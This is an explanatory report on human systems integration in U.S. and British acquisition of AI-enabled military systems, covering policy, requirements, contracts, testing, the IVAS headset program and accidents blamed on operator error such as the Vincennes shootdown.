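# Human Systems Integration in the Acquisition of AI-Enabled Military Systems: Why Human Performance Is Often Under-Weighted

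## What human systems integration is and where it enters a defense program

Human systems integration (HSI) is the systems engineering and management work that fits a system to the people who use, maintain and support it. It is part of defense acquisition, in which a defense ministry decides what it needs, pays companies to build it, tests the result and delivers it to troops. HSI specialists work out how many people a new system needs, who those people should be, what they have to learn, what they see on their screens and whether the system might injure them. Most public documents on HSI are American.

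Armed forces now buy AI-enabled systems, in which a machine-learning component does part of the sensing, judging, planning or acting. A person usually still checks the component's output or acts on it, so how well the system works depends on that person as well as on the software. Human systems integration (HSI) is the part of the acquisition process that deals with the person.

### The seven domains

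The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) divides the work into seven domains. To see how they differ, suppose the Army buys a targeting aid for a command post. The software takes video from drones, draws a box around anything it classifies as an enemy vehicle, gives each box a confidence score, and ranks the boxes by priority. A soldier confirms or rejects each box before anyone fires.

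- Human factors engineering: the design of displays, controls and tasks around human abilities and limits. On the targeting aid, rejecting a box should take no more effort than confirming one.
- Manpower: the number of people the system needs. One soldier may be able to check the boxes from two drones but not from six.
- Personnel: the aptitudes, skills and experience those people need. The Army has to decide whether the job calls for an imagery analyst or whether any soldier in the command post can do it.
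- Training: what they learn and practice. A course could include pictures on which the software fails, such as vehicles under snow, or only pictures on which it succeeds.
- Safety and occupational health: accidents, injuries and illness. A box drawn around a friendly truck is a safety hazard, and so is a twelve-hour shift in front of flickering video.
- Force protection and survivability: protection of the people from attack. The radio traffic between drones and command post may give away where the soldiers are.
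- Habitability: living and working conditions. The computers that run the software heat the tent and fill it with noise.

A decision in one domain usually creates demands in another. If the software sorts vehicles well, the Army may save manpower by cutting the crew from two soldiers to one. The remaining soldier then needs more skill and longer training, and has nobody to take over when tired. The "integration" in the name refers to these trade-offs. In the guidebook, the department also warns program managers about designs that rely heavily on new software to reduce staff, and advises them to keep an alternative design ready in case the software performs worse than expected.

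The Army built the first large program of this kind in the 1980s and called it MANPRINT, short for Manpower and Personnel Integration. It was based on the idea that hardware, software and people together produce performance, so a weapon that does well on the test bench but badly in soldiers' hands is a bad weapon. *Human Systems Integration*, an encyclopedia article for systems engineers by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, traces HSI to the Defense Department's "total system approach" to acquisition. The guidebook expresses this approach as "system = hardware + software + human".

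The formula affects what tests need to measure. Suppose the software draws 100 boxes, and ten of them are on tractors or friendly trucks. If the soldier catches six of those errors, four wrong targets get through. Testers could find the ten errors by testing the software alone, but they couldn't calculate from that how many would get past the soldier.

### What a machine-learning component changes for the user

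A conventional ballistic computer calculates where a shell will land from formulas that engineers wrote. The engineers know which winds and temperatures the formulas hold for, and can print those limits in a manual. The developers of the targeting aid instead collect thousands of labeled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. Because no one writes down what a tank looks like, the developers cannot look up which pictures the model will get wrong. They can measure its error rate on a set of test pictures, but that rate holds only for very similar pictures.

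The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which sets the ministry's rules for projects that include AI, acknowledges that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside the operating context it was designed for, or guaranteed to be free of errors within it. It adds that developers are unlikely to find it feasible to identify every input that falls outside the design. Project teams must therefore define the operating context and explain it to operators. This helps, but a soldier whose manual says that a targeting aid works in daylight over temperate farmland will probably still have to judge whether a hazy afternoon counts as daylight.

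The soldier uses a mental model, a belief about how the system works, to predict what it will do. After some weeks, the soldier may notice that the software confuses combine harvesters with armored vehicles and start double-checking every box it draws in a wheat field. Then the developers retrain the software on new pictures and send out an update, which fixes the harvester problem but may introduce another confusion that the soldier has never seen. Older equipment changed too, but a radar set might behave the same way for years, while developers can replace a trained model every few weeks.

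Defense researchers often describe the soldier and the software as a human-machine team, meaning that both pursue the same goal, affect the situation and coordinate their actions. The targeting aid qualifies if its ranking steers what the soldier looks at and the soldier's rejections change the ranking, but a thermal sight that only brightens the picture does not. In *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of research on such teams for defense, Patel, Boardman and colleagues argue that the benefit will depend on understanding the relative strengths of people and machines and on how designers combine them. The UK Ministry of Defence includes in the team not just the operator but also the people who support, train and maintain the system.

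### The instruction and its present status

The main American rule on HSI is DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, dated April 1, 2022. Its central passage, reproduced in the guidebook, gives three duties to the program manager, who runs a single program and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. In services that have a "capability developer", the duties also fall on that official. The first is to plan and carry out an HSI program from the first user requirements until the military disposes of the system. The second is to weigh the domains against one another, document the risks to people's readiness and make sure the engineering uses data on human performance. The third is to bring HSI specialists into the working groups that write and review program documents.

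The instruction has remained in effect through the reforms of 2025 and 2026, at least up to late August 2026. The U.S. Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions, has entries up to August 28, 2026, and shows 5000.95 with its original date and no amendment. The department still relies on the instruction and the 2022 guidebook on its *Human Systems Integration* page.

SC Media reports that a September 2025 executive order renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, and that in November the department renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System. In the Air Force, "portfolio acquisition executives" are replacing program executive officers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*. Instruction 5000.95 may also change. GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting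 Systems and Processes*, a market analysis for contractors, reports that the department plans to update the 5000-series instructions, which include 5000.95, to cut regulation.

### From requirement to contract

A program starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do. The manager's first duty under 5000.95 also starts here, because the HSI program has to run from "initial user requirements". For the targeting aid, somebody would have to state early on who will use it, in what conditions, and how well that person must perform with it.

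The process for approving such statements has recently changed. For two decades the services sent their larger requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), in which a council of senior officers reviewed and validated them. The U.S. Department of Defense's August 2025 memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, began to dismantle JCIDS. It directed the council to stop validating the services' own documents as far as the law allows, and to rank the joint force's main operational problems each year instead. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the replacement of JCIDS to January 15, 2026. Each service now determines its own requirements. The U.S. Air Force, for example, is using provisional rules, its *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process*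 (2026), while its staff finish the permanent ones.

A key performance parameter is a requirement so important that missing it can stop or restructure a program. It normally has a threshold, the lowest acceptable value, and an objective, a better value that the service would like to reach. What the parameter measures affects whether the program has to test human performance. If the parameter for the targeting aid is "the software classifies 90 percent of vehicles correctly", the contractor can meet it without testing any soldiers. The program has to recruit soldiers and time them if the parameter is instead "a trained soldier using the aid rejects 90 percent of wrong boxes within ten seconds".

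Under JCIDS, only some HSI domains fed directly into key performance parameters. In a summary of the old manual, the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) named force protection and survivability as the relevant parameters. The force protection and survivability domain supplied the force protection parameter with requirements for keeping personnel safe and alive. The safety and occupational health domain also contributed to that parameter. HSI considerations in general appeared under "other system attributes", where they counted if they had a major effect on the system. Armor for the command post therefore had a clear route to the top rank of requirements, while the soldier's accuracy with the display had to be justified case by case. The services now control their own requirements, so each can largely decide whether to keep this arrangement.

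The next step is the contract. The instruction binds the program manager but not the company that does most of the work, whose obligations come from its contract. The manager can write a standard into that contract, SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), which lists what contractors have to do for HSI during design, development, test, production, use and disposal. SAE, an engineering standards body, numbers each "shall" statement separately so that a program can select the ones it wants. Depending on the selection, the contract may require less than the policy does. The manager's duty to include HSI specialists in the groups that draft program documents is most useful at this point, because a specialist who joins after the contract is signed has to ask the company for work it never priced.

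### Design, testing and fielding

According to the guidebook, the manager should have an HSI plan before the program enters engineering and manufacturing development, the phase in which the contractor settles the detailed design. Specialists then break the mission into functions, assign each function to a person or a machine, and analyze the tasks left to the person. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) requires the manager's engineers to test features and usability with end users, frequently and repeatedly, under defined operational conditions. The second duty in 5000.95 matters most here, because trade-offs among the domains are design decisions. If tests with soldiers show that a crowded screen slows them down, the manager can pay for a better screen, a second soldier or a longer training course, and should record the reason for the choice.

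The U.S. Department of Defense also expects programs to quantify human performance. It lists expected human error rates among the inputs to a program's affordability assessment and recommends human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that people will perform their tasks as intended over a given time under realistic conditions. For the targeting aid, analysts would need to know how often a soldier who sees a wrong box confirms it.

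Testing is either developmental or operational, and a system can pass the first and fail the second with no change to its software. In developmental testing, the program office and the contractor check whether the design meets its specification, often with engineers at the controls and in conditions they have chosen. They might run the targeting aid on ten thousand recorded video frames, count the errors and go back to the design. In operational testing, representative military users try the system under realistic conditions, and for larger programs an organization independent of the developer runs the test. An ordinary headquarters unit, with only the training that every other unit will get, would use the aid on a night exercise with a poor radio link and an opponent who sets out decoys.

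Under 5000.95, the manager must use human performance data from developmental tests to inform the remaining trade-offs, and must keep documenting the risks that developmental and operational tests reveal. The manager no longer controls the conditions in operational testing, but HSI specialists should by then have contributed to the documents, which can reasonably be read to include the test plans. Testers also have new guidance. The Defense Acquisition University's log lists an instruction on operational testing in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025. In August 2025 the department also adopted human readiness levels, a nine-step scale for how ready a technology is for safe and effective human use (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025).

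Units receive the system during fielding, which follows the tests. In its guidebook, the department tells HSI practitioners to make sure that the staffing and training reported at earlier reviews appear in the actual personnel rosters, training plans and budgets. It also calls for studies of which skills soldiers lose fastest. The HSI program, and the manager's duties with it, continue until the system is disposed of. For a radar this work is mostly upkeep, but for the targeting aid it covers every retrained model the developers release, each of which may make errors the soldiers have never seen.

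### The acquisition pathways

This sequence fits a tank or an aircraft best. Since 2020, program managers have been able to choose among the six routes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020). ExecutiveGov's *DOD Updates Acquisition Framework for Software, Major Procurements; Mike Coolican Quoted* lists them as urgent capabilities, mid-tier procurement, major capabilities, software, business systems and services. The choice depends on how urgent the need is, how mature the technology is and whether the program is buying mainly hardware or software.

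The AI-enabled targeting aid would probably take the software pathway, which has a planning phase and an execution phase. Developers deliver working software to users at least once a year, often much sooner, so requirements, design, testing and fielding overlap and repeat. This partly suits HSI, because the program needs a written agreement that commits operational users to take part throughout, and complaints about a bad display can reach the developers within weeks. But the pathway has no engineering and manufacturing development phase, so the program can't use the guidebook's deadline for the HSI plan, which is tied to that phase. Instruction 5000.95 calls only for an HSI program "appropriate to the system's acquisition pathway". In 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged that its HSI community was still defining what that meant for each pathway, and promised to explain it in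 future updates to the guidebook. On its web page, the department still refers readers to the guidebook for best practice. In 2023, however, SAE International added advice on matching its standard to the pathways, which a manager can use when writing the contract.

### British policy

The UK Ministry of Defence calls its version Human Factors Integration, which *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014) describes as identifying and trading off the considerations about people that could affect a capability. Workshop slides published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) date the first edition of that policy to 2010 and practical guidance for project teams to 2001. The larger difference from American practice is that the ministry has separate rules for AI. These require project teams to apply human-centered design throughout a system's life,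 to write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and to analyze which functions fall to people and which to the AI at every level of autonomy. Teams must also involve users in testing after software updates and after retraining, which none of the three duties in Instruction 5000.95 mentions. Teams "must" apply the design approach, but giving it appropriate resources is only a "should", which the ministry defines as recommended practice. According to a footnote, the general human factors policy, its standard and its technical guides do not specifically address AI. The second part of the AI rules, which contains the guidance on how to comply, is not open to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. In the cover note to the first part, the ministry describes much of what it demands as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in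 development.

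## How human performance drops out of requirements, contracts and budgets

The American and British policies have been in place for years, yet troops still complain about the software they receive. Some American service members run commercial tools alongside the official ones because they find the commercial tools easier to use. In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, Ratanaphruks (2026), a human factors researcher and strategy consultant to defense companies, suggests three reasons why HSI policy so often fails to shape the finished product. Contracts often leave out human factors work, users see the design too rarely to change it, and traditional contractors tend to put their human factors staff in compliance offices, away from the people who write the software.

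The requirement given earlier for the targeting aid, that a trained soldier must reject 90 percent of wrong boxes within ten seconds, is enough to show how each of these works.

### Writing the requirement

The problem starts before any contract exists, because this requirement competes with others that are much easier to write. To check that a truck can drive 400 kilometers on a full tank, testers need a truck, a road and fuel. The soldier's requirement has to specify how much training counts as "trained", whether the soldier has slept, and whether the software's mistakes look like tanks or like barns. It also needs a limit on how many correct boxes the soldier may reject, because otherwise a soldier who rejected every box would easily pass.

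It is also expensive to test. If one box in ten is wrong, soldiers must review about 1,000 boxes to see 100 wrong ones. If they reject 90 of them, the true rejection rate for wrong boxes could still plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because one soldier's answers tend to resemble each other.

An officer with a deadline can set a numerical requirement for the software alone and write that the display must be "easy to use". That phrase has no threshold, so no test can show that the display fails to meet it. In a 2016 opinion article, *One way to improve defense acquisitions*, Gomez complains that the desire to add functions to a system often overshadows HSI, and that programs add them before assessing what people can do. Ratanaphruks notes that programs are often not required to make HSI a key performance parameter, or even a key system attribute,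 the next rank down.

### Contract, schedule and organization

If the soldier's requirement survives, the government next publishes a solicitation, which tells companies what to offer and how officials will score the bids. Suppose one company includes $3 million for repeated trials with soldiers, while its rival includes none and bids $3 million less. If the scoring gives points for price and none for human factors, including the trials lowers the first company's score. Drawing on an earlier report by Savage-Knepshield, Ratanaphruks writes that bidders in price competitions often leave out human factors work, particularly when they offer a prefabricated design, a prototype or something based on a commercial product. Many AI-enabled systems probably fit that description, because the software already exists in some form.

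Gomez proposes making HSI an evaluation factor in source selection, so that a more expensive bidder can offset its higher price with a better HSI score. The manager can also copy clauses from the SAE standard into the contract. But those clauses describe the work the contractor has to do, and it can do all of that work and still deliver a display on which soldiers miss a third of the wrong boxes. The contract therefore has to include the 90 percent figure as well.

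Even then, soldiers may test the system too late for their findings to change it easily. Major programs have traditionally advanced through a few milestone reviews, where officials consider human factors evidence along with other documents before approving the next phase. Suppose the developers of the targeting aid produce a new version every two weeks, but soldiers first try it for a review after eighteen months, when it is on version 39. The soldiers take seventeen seconds to reject a box because the button is in a submenu. Moving the button in version 2 would have taken an afternoon, but now it means changing the manual, the training course and several screens that depend on the menu. Algarín (2016), in *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, cites estimates that design decisions made by Milestone B, when the government awards the development contract, determine about 70 percent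 of a system's lifetime cost. Repairing a mistake after Milestone B costs three to ten times as much as the original work.

The budget makes late changes harder still. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes programs that must secure long-range funding before anyone fully understands what they will cost. When costs grow, programs usually buy fewer units, scale back what they promised or accept deficient systems years late. Usability trials are easy to cut at that point because the savings appear in this year's budget, while the costs of slower soldiers and longer training courses appear later and mostly in other budgets.

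The remaining cause is where companies place their human factors engineers. In a commercial software firm, designers usually sit with the developers and change the product from week to week. In a traditional defense contractor, according to Ratanaphruks, human factors engineers typically work in a systems or safety organization and check compliance. Such an engineer might receive the finished screen of the targeting aid, confirm that the letters are large enough and the colors distinct, and sign the form, since the submenu breaks no rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2023) similarly lists HSI under "specialty engineering", as a task of the lead systems engineer. That engineer works for the program manager, who Ratanaphruks thinks often decides in practice whether human factors work happens at all.

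This account rests on practitioners' reports and earlier studies. Ratanaphruks calls the three mechanisms likely explanations and does not estimate how many requirements disappear at each stage, so their relative importance is unknown. The contractual mechanism seems the easiest to measure and fix, since a company has little reason to hire designers or schedule trials that nobody pays for.

### Ten software programs

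Ratanaphruks also scored ten military programs in which software is central, to see whether some ways of buying software are associated with better treatment of its users. Four of the score's five equally weighted dimensions cover how the government bought the software and how the contractor built it, including the acquisition pathway and signs of regular contact with users. The fifth covers results, such as government testers' findings and whether users adopted the product. All the evidence came from public sources, mainly press releases, official reports and news articles.

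The three highest-scoring programs were TITAN, an Army ground station for intelligence and targeting data; KRADOS, Air Force software for planning air operations; and the Army's IVAS headset, which Ratanaphruks scored together with its successor. All three use newer acquisition pathways and flexible agreements instead of standard procurement contracts. The low scorers included JBC-P, which gives vehicle crews a shared map and messages, and DCGS-A, the Army's system for analyzing intelligence. Programs that began before the 2020s generally scored lower.

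DCGS-A is the clearest case of failure in the sample. Its usability problems frustrated analysts so much that they preferred commercial alternatives. The Army later moved to more modern development practices and a vendor with more software experience, and Ratanaphruks judges that this has substantially addressed the problems. Because the Army made both changes together, we can't tell which one helped.

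AFATDS, the Army's software for directing artillery fire, scored well on both development practice and results, even though most of its contractors are traditional. Army human factors specialists took part through MANPRINT and through Soldier-Centered Agile, a method the Army used to modernize version 7.0. Developers using this method schedule sessions with soldiers during their regular development cycles and use what they learn to decide the next trade-off. In traditional programs, soldiers more often validate an existing design. AFATDS suggests that a traditional contractor can produce usable software if someone arranges for soldiers to see it often enough, and that the type of company may matter less than the ranking implies.

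The ranking needs caution. Programs on newer pathways score higher partly because the pathway is part of the score. A fairer check is to compare the first four dimensions with the fifth, which covers results. Ratanaphruks finds a general upward trend in that comparison and claims only an association, but with ten programs, one or two could create or hide the trend. Most of the programs are also Army programs. Ratanaphruks acknowledges that testers and journalists have had more years to find fault with older programs, and a new program may score well because little evidence about it exists yet.

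Ratanaphruks writes that IVAS appears to be performing well now and would probably have had a lower results score before a new contractor took over. But when the paper came out in April 2026, the successor system was still a prototype, and the Army had decided not to field any of the headsets it had already bought.

### HSI words and program results

In an older statistical study of bigger programs, Algarín collected 546 documents from 16 major defense programs, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship and a mine-resistant vehicle. She counted the HSI-related words in each document and sorted them into three groups: manpower, personnel and training; environment, safety and health; and human factors engineering, together with habitability and survivability. She then looked for a statistical link between the share of such words and cost overruns, schedule slips and failures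 to meet performance goals, using separate documents for the data on these problems.

Her method was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For schedule slips, it produced this equation:

log-odds of a schedule breach = 0.06 − 0.74 × (percentage of manpower, personnel and training words)

The equation gives a 34 percent chance of a schedule breach if such words make up 1 percent of a document, and a 19 percent chance if they make up 2 percent. Algarín ran six analyses of this kind and found a statistically significant model in four, using a looser threshold than usual (0.10 instead of 0.05). In two of the others, which used GAO's assessments of total cost and unit cost, manpower, personnel and training words were again associated with fewer overruns.

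In the fourth, which compared budget requests with actual spending, the same words were associated with *more* overspending, as were words about environment, safety and health. Human factors words were associated with less overspending. Algarín reports these contradictions but still concludes that including HSI early may bring some benefit.

The models explain little, with a fit (Nagelkerke R²) of 0.06 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The schedule model correctly flagged only 5 of the 146 documents for which a breach had occurred. She found no significant model for performance failures, which isn't surprising, because only 9 of 509 documents had such a failure.

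A deeper problem with the word counts is that Algarín's list includes "performance", "management", "operational" and "security", so a sentence about the performance of a jet engine counts as human factors content. Documents from the same program also share a manager, a budget and a history, so the 546 documents amount to far fewer than 546 independent cases. Algarín recommends *early* attention to HSI, but her equations don't account for when each document was written. Trouble in a program might also change how people write about its staff.

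None of Algarín's outcomes measures how well people did their jobs with the equipment, which is what HSI is mainly meant to improve. Even a perfect study of those outcomes would miss this, because a program can finish on time, within budget and with every technical parameter met, and still deliver a display that soldiers switch off.

### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a goggle that lays maps, symbols and images from thermal and low-light sensors over a soldier's view. In November 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, to develop it from the company's HoloLens headset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

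The program was designed to avoid late feedback. The Army ran it on a fast pathway for prototypes and called its method Soldier Centered Design. Soldiers tried successive versions of the headset at "user juries" and at larger field events called Soldier Touch Points, and the developers changed it in response to the soldiers' survey answers. User acceptance was a core metric of the project.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had surveyed soldiers about acceptance of the headset but had never defined the minimum level that would show it met their needs. Army policy did not require them to. Officials at Army Futures Command, which handled the requirements, took acceptance to mean a soldier doing the job "better and quicker", without attaching a number to it. The Army planned to buy 121,500 headsets, and the auditors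 warned that it could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. They recommended that the Army define a minimum acceptance level before the next touch point and adopt a policy requiring all its programs to set their own.

The Army's acquisition chief disagreed with much of this. He said the $21.88 billion was a ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign buyers. He argued that soldiers' acceptance of new equipment is hard to measure objectively because it varies with fatigue, weather, experience and familiarity with the old equipment. He noted that soldiers had at first disliked night vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced their horses. He added that programs differ and that fixed measures could make the Army less agile. In his view, soldiers' feedback was meant to guide design trade-offs, and the auditors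 were wrong to make it the deciding factor for production.

Some of this is persuasive. An army that had required 80 percent approval of the first night vision goggles might have given up on them too early. But the auditors had asked each program to set its own number, not for all programs to use the same one. The argument from horses and machine guns also applies only to what soldiers like, not to how many targets they hit or how fast, which testers can measure.

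They did so two months later. In May and June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its current equipment, and soldiers shot on three live-fire ranges with both. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approved the plan and observed. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the company accomplished its missions more successfully with its current equipment. On the range where soldiers maneuvered in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, eyestrain, nausea or neck strain. They also complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe. More than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms within three hours, according to Stars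 and Stripes (2022).

In December 2020, the Pentagon had authorized the Army to buy up to 10,000 IVAS headsets, on condition that it fix the problems from earlier tests. After the 2022 results, the Army went ahead with 5,000 of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor, and planned a redesigned version 1.2 for full production. The Army never put version 1.1 through operational testing, according to GAO's July 2026 assessment of weapon programs. The program office held its own events with version 1.2 in 2024, but DOT&E noted that they were not meant to represent operational conditions. The real assessment of that version was due in April 2025. A later edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* records that the Army canceled the assessment that month, approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to the defense technology company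 Anduril, and decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS again.

Almost 10,000 IVAS headsets are now going into storage. GAO puts the cost of the program at about $1.8 billion. It gave IVAS its top rating for collecting user feedback at the start and end, but found that the program had not adequately incorporated that feedback into the design. Soldiers had complained about the weight on their helmets and the poor picture in low light, and version 1.2 did not adequately address either problem.

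A threshold for user performance might have stopped the purchase of version 1.0, since a headset that leaves a company fighting worse than it did with its old goggles would fail almost any reasonable one. But the program had other problems. In Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*, an Army spokesperson said that the reliability of the first headsets was "not acceptable", and that version 1.2 performed well enough but cost too much to produce in quantity. An assistant inspector general blamed fast-moving requirements, which led the program to adopt immature technology. A threshold would not have fixed the price or the sensors, but it would have forced an earlier decision about them, before the Army had paid for most of the headsets.

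AI has a larger part in the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). Anduril has a prototype contract worth $159 million, and the start-up Rivet has one worth $195 million. *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Elbit America won a third, worth $120.5 million, in March 2026, and that its partner Booz Allen Hamilton will supply AI-enabled data processing. Anduril's software uses machine learning to detect, track and classify objects around the wearer. If the Army puts it in the headset, soldiers will have to judge the software's labels as well as bear the headset's weight. Anduril has built hundreds of headsets, some of which the 75th Ranger Regiment has tested, and plans to supply an upgraded version for tests in early 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*. The Army may choose among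 the competitors in 2028. The Congressional Research Service lists user acceptance first among the open issues and suggests that Congress could require the Army to assess it.

### What the 2025 reforms change

The Pentagon's 2025 reforms rest on the view that process is the main obstacle. Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the military and stands to gain from faster buying, calls the old requirements system, JCIDS, a "mega-bureaucracy" that slows the delivery of equipment. GAO's auditors, who have no such interest, agree with much of this. They report that major programs now take more than twelve years on average to deliver a first capability, and that programs pass early reviews on "paperwork and promises" instead of demonstrated performance. The Space Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before terminating it in April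 2026.

An HSI plan can be part of that paperwork. If developers wait four months while a manager gets the plan approved, soldiers have to wait longer to try the product. GAO recommends following leading commercial companies, which build a minimal product, test it with users, revise it and hold back their largest investments until the design is proven. Ratanaphruks gives two military examples. ATAK, a smartphone map application, began with special operations forces and spread to civilian first responders. Raven Sentry, an AI-enabled tool, warned of coming attacks in Afghanistan. Small teams developed both in close contact with users, without the traditional sequence of reviews. Both examples were chosen after they had succeeded, though, and a fair comparison would include the fast projects that failed.

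IVAS had quick iterations, a flexible agreement, a commercial technology company and soldiers involved at every stage. GAO explains that the program produced thousands of headsets before operational tests had shown that they met users' needs, so the iterations had little effect on spending. The critics of HSI paperwork and the inspector general's auditors therefore disagree less than they seem to. Frequent contact with users can replace many documents, but a program still needs to decide in advance which results would stop the purchase.

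The reforms help with some of the causes that Ratanaphruks describes. Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025), each portfolio acquisition executive controls a full team of experts and can move money and quickly adjust a system's features. That should shorten the wait between a soldier's complaint and a new version, and it could bring human factors specialists closer to decision-makers. An article on product support in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) presents HSI as a natural part of the strategy, because the strategy encourages managers to work with troops and make adjustments. But the stated purpose of the new powers is to deliver "on time and under budget", and neither goal depends on how well soldiers perform.

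The effect of ending JCIDS, which leaves each service to set its own requirements, is less certain. According to AFACPO's digest of new policy documents, the joint-level replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, covers joint operational problems, force design and the needs of regional commanders. An individual soldier's accuracy at a display is unlikely to come up there. HSI loses little priority, since the JCIDS manual mostly listed it among the "other system attributes", but the services no longer have a shared instruction to consider it. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon has ordered each service to review its own requirements process and is removing references to JCIDS from existing directives.

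HSI has a firmer basis in statute, which a memorandum can't repeal. DeLuca, in a briefing on HSI policy, quotes a 2019 statute that directs the Secretary of Defense, acting through the under secretary for acquisition, to coordinate and manage HSI across the department's programs. But the quoted passage sets no level of human performance that a program has to reach.

For the targeting aid, much now depends on the portfolio acquisition executive. If soldiers take seventeen seconds to reject a wrong box and the limit is ten, the executive can have the developers move the button this month and pay for the change with money from elsewhere in the portfolio. But an executive who is behind schedule could relax the limit instead, and the joint council that used to validate the services' larger requirements would probably never find out.

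## How design faults come to be recorded as operator error

An accident may be the first sign that a program has relaxed its limit. Suppose the Army fields the targeting aid with the reject button still in its submenu, and a soldier runs out of time to reject a box around a friendly truck. The investigators can correctly write that the soldier failed to verify the target, and recommend a reprimand and a refresher course. They can also write that rejecting a box took seventeen seconds when the soldier had ten, which calls for a new display and a time limit in the next program's requirements. If they record only the soldier's error, the people who write requirements won't learn about the design fault, and the next contractor may also put the button in a submenu.

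In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page investigation found that the data link between ships and aircraft and the system for identifying friendly aircraft had both been failing for weeks. In its short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group, and does not mention the equipment. The Navy relieved the captain. The equipment may have failed because of poor maintenance rather than poor design, but an engineer who read only the summary would see no equipment problem to fix.

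### Ding's argument

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks design faults are often recorded as operator error. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that choices about how to buy and develop software, sometimes made decades before an accident, make users likely to fail. He mainly criticizes the "waterfall" model, in which a program sets its requirements first and then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software in sequence. Because operators comment only near the end, confusing displays remain when the system enters service, developers don't learn how crews will use it, and faults that testers find go uncorrected.

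In 1991 a U.S. Army Patriot air and missile defense battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The longer the battery's computer ran, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Ding contrasts his theory with two older ones. He objects that studies in both traditions concentrate on what happens after the military receives the software, and so leave out the contractor. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone can step in. According to research on high reliability organizations, some organizations can run such systems safely if they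 have experienced operators and learn from failures.

He uses process tracing, which means reconstructing the chain of events in a case and checking which theory's predictions it fits. The best evidence for his theory would be a known hazard that came from the way the software was developed, did not make the system more complex and could not have been fixed by training. He also looks for signs that the development process produced the complexity or the unprepared crews that the other theories use to explain accidents. He chose three accidents that other scholars usually explain by complexity or poor training, and added one success. Besides official reports, he used declassified documents, an archived forum on computer mishaps, and interviews with contractors and officials. He needed the additional sources because, according to an accident specialist he interviewed, boards of inquiry consist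 mostly of military operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials.

### The Vincennes and the McCain

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would. Aegis did not display the rate of altitude change, so during the fight an operator had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times.

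Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s. He told Ding that RCA sent the Navy a requirements document and then got one meeting of a few hours to discuss it. His managers had some good reasons to refuse. The display was short of space, more information might overload the operators, and the width of the radar beam could distort the calculation. They also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

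A second design fault may have contributed. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number went to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong plane's altitude, with no alert about the change.

The Navy's investigation and Congress both attributed the disaster mainly to human error. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the official 153-page report and none to RCA, which built the display. RCA's absence is striking, although an inquiry into a decision to fire will naturally mention the captain often.

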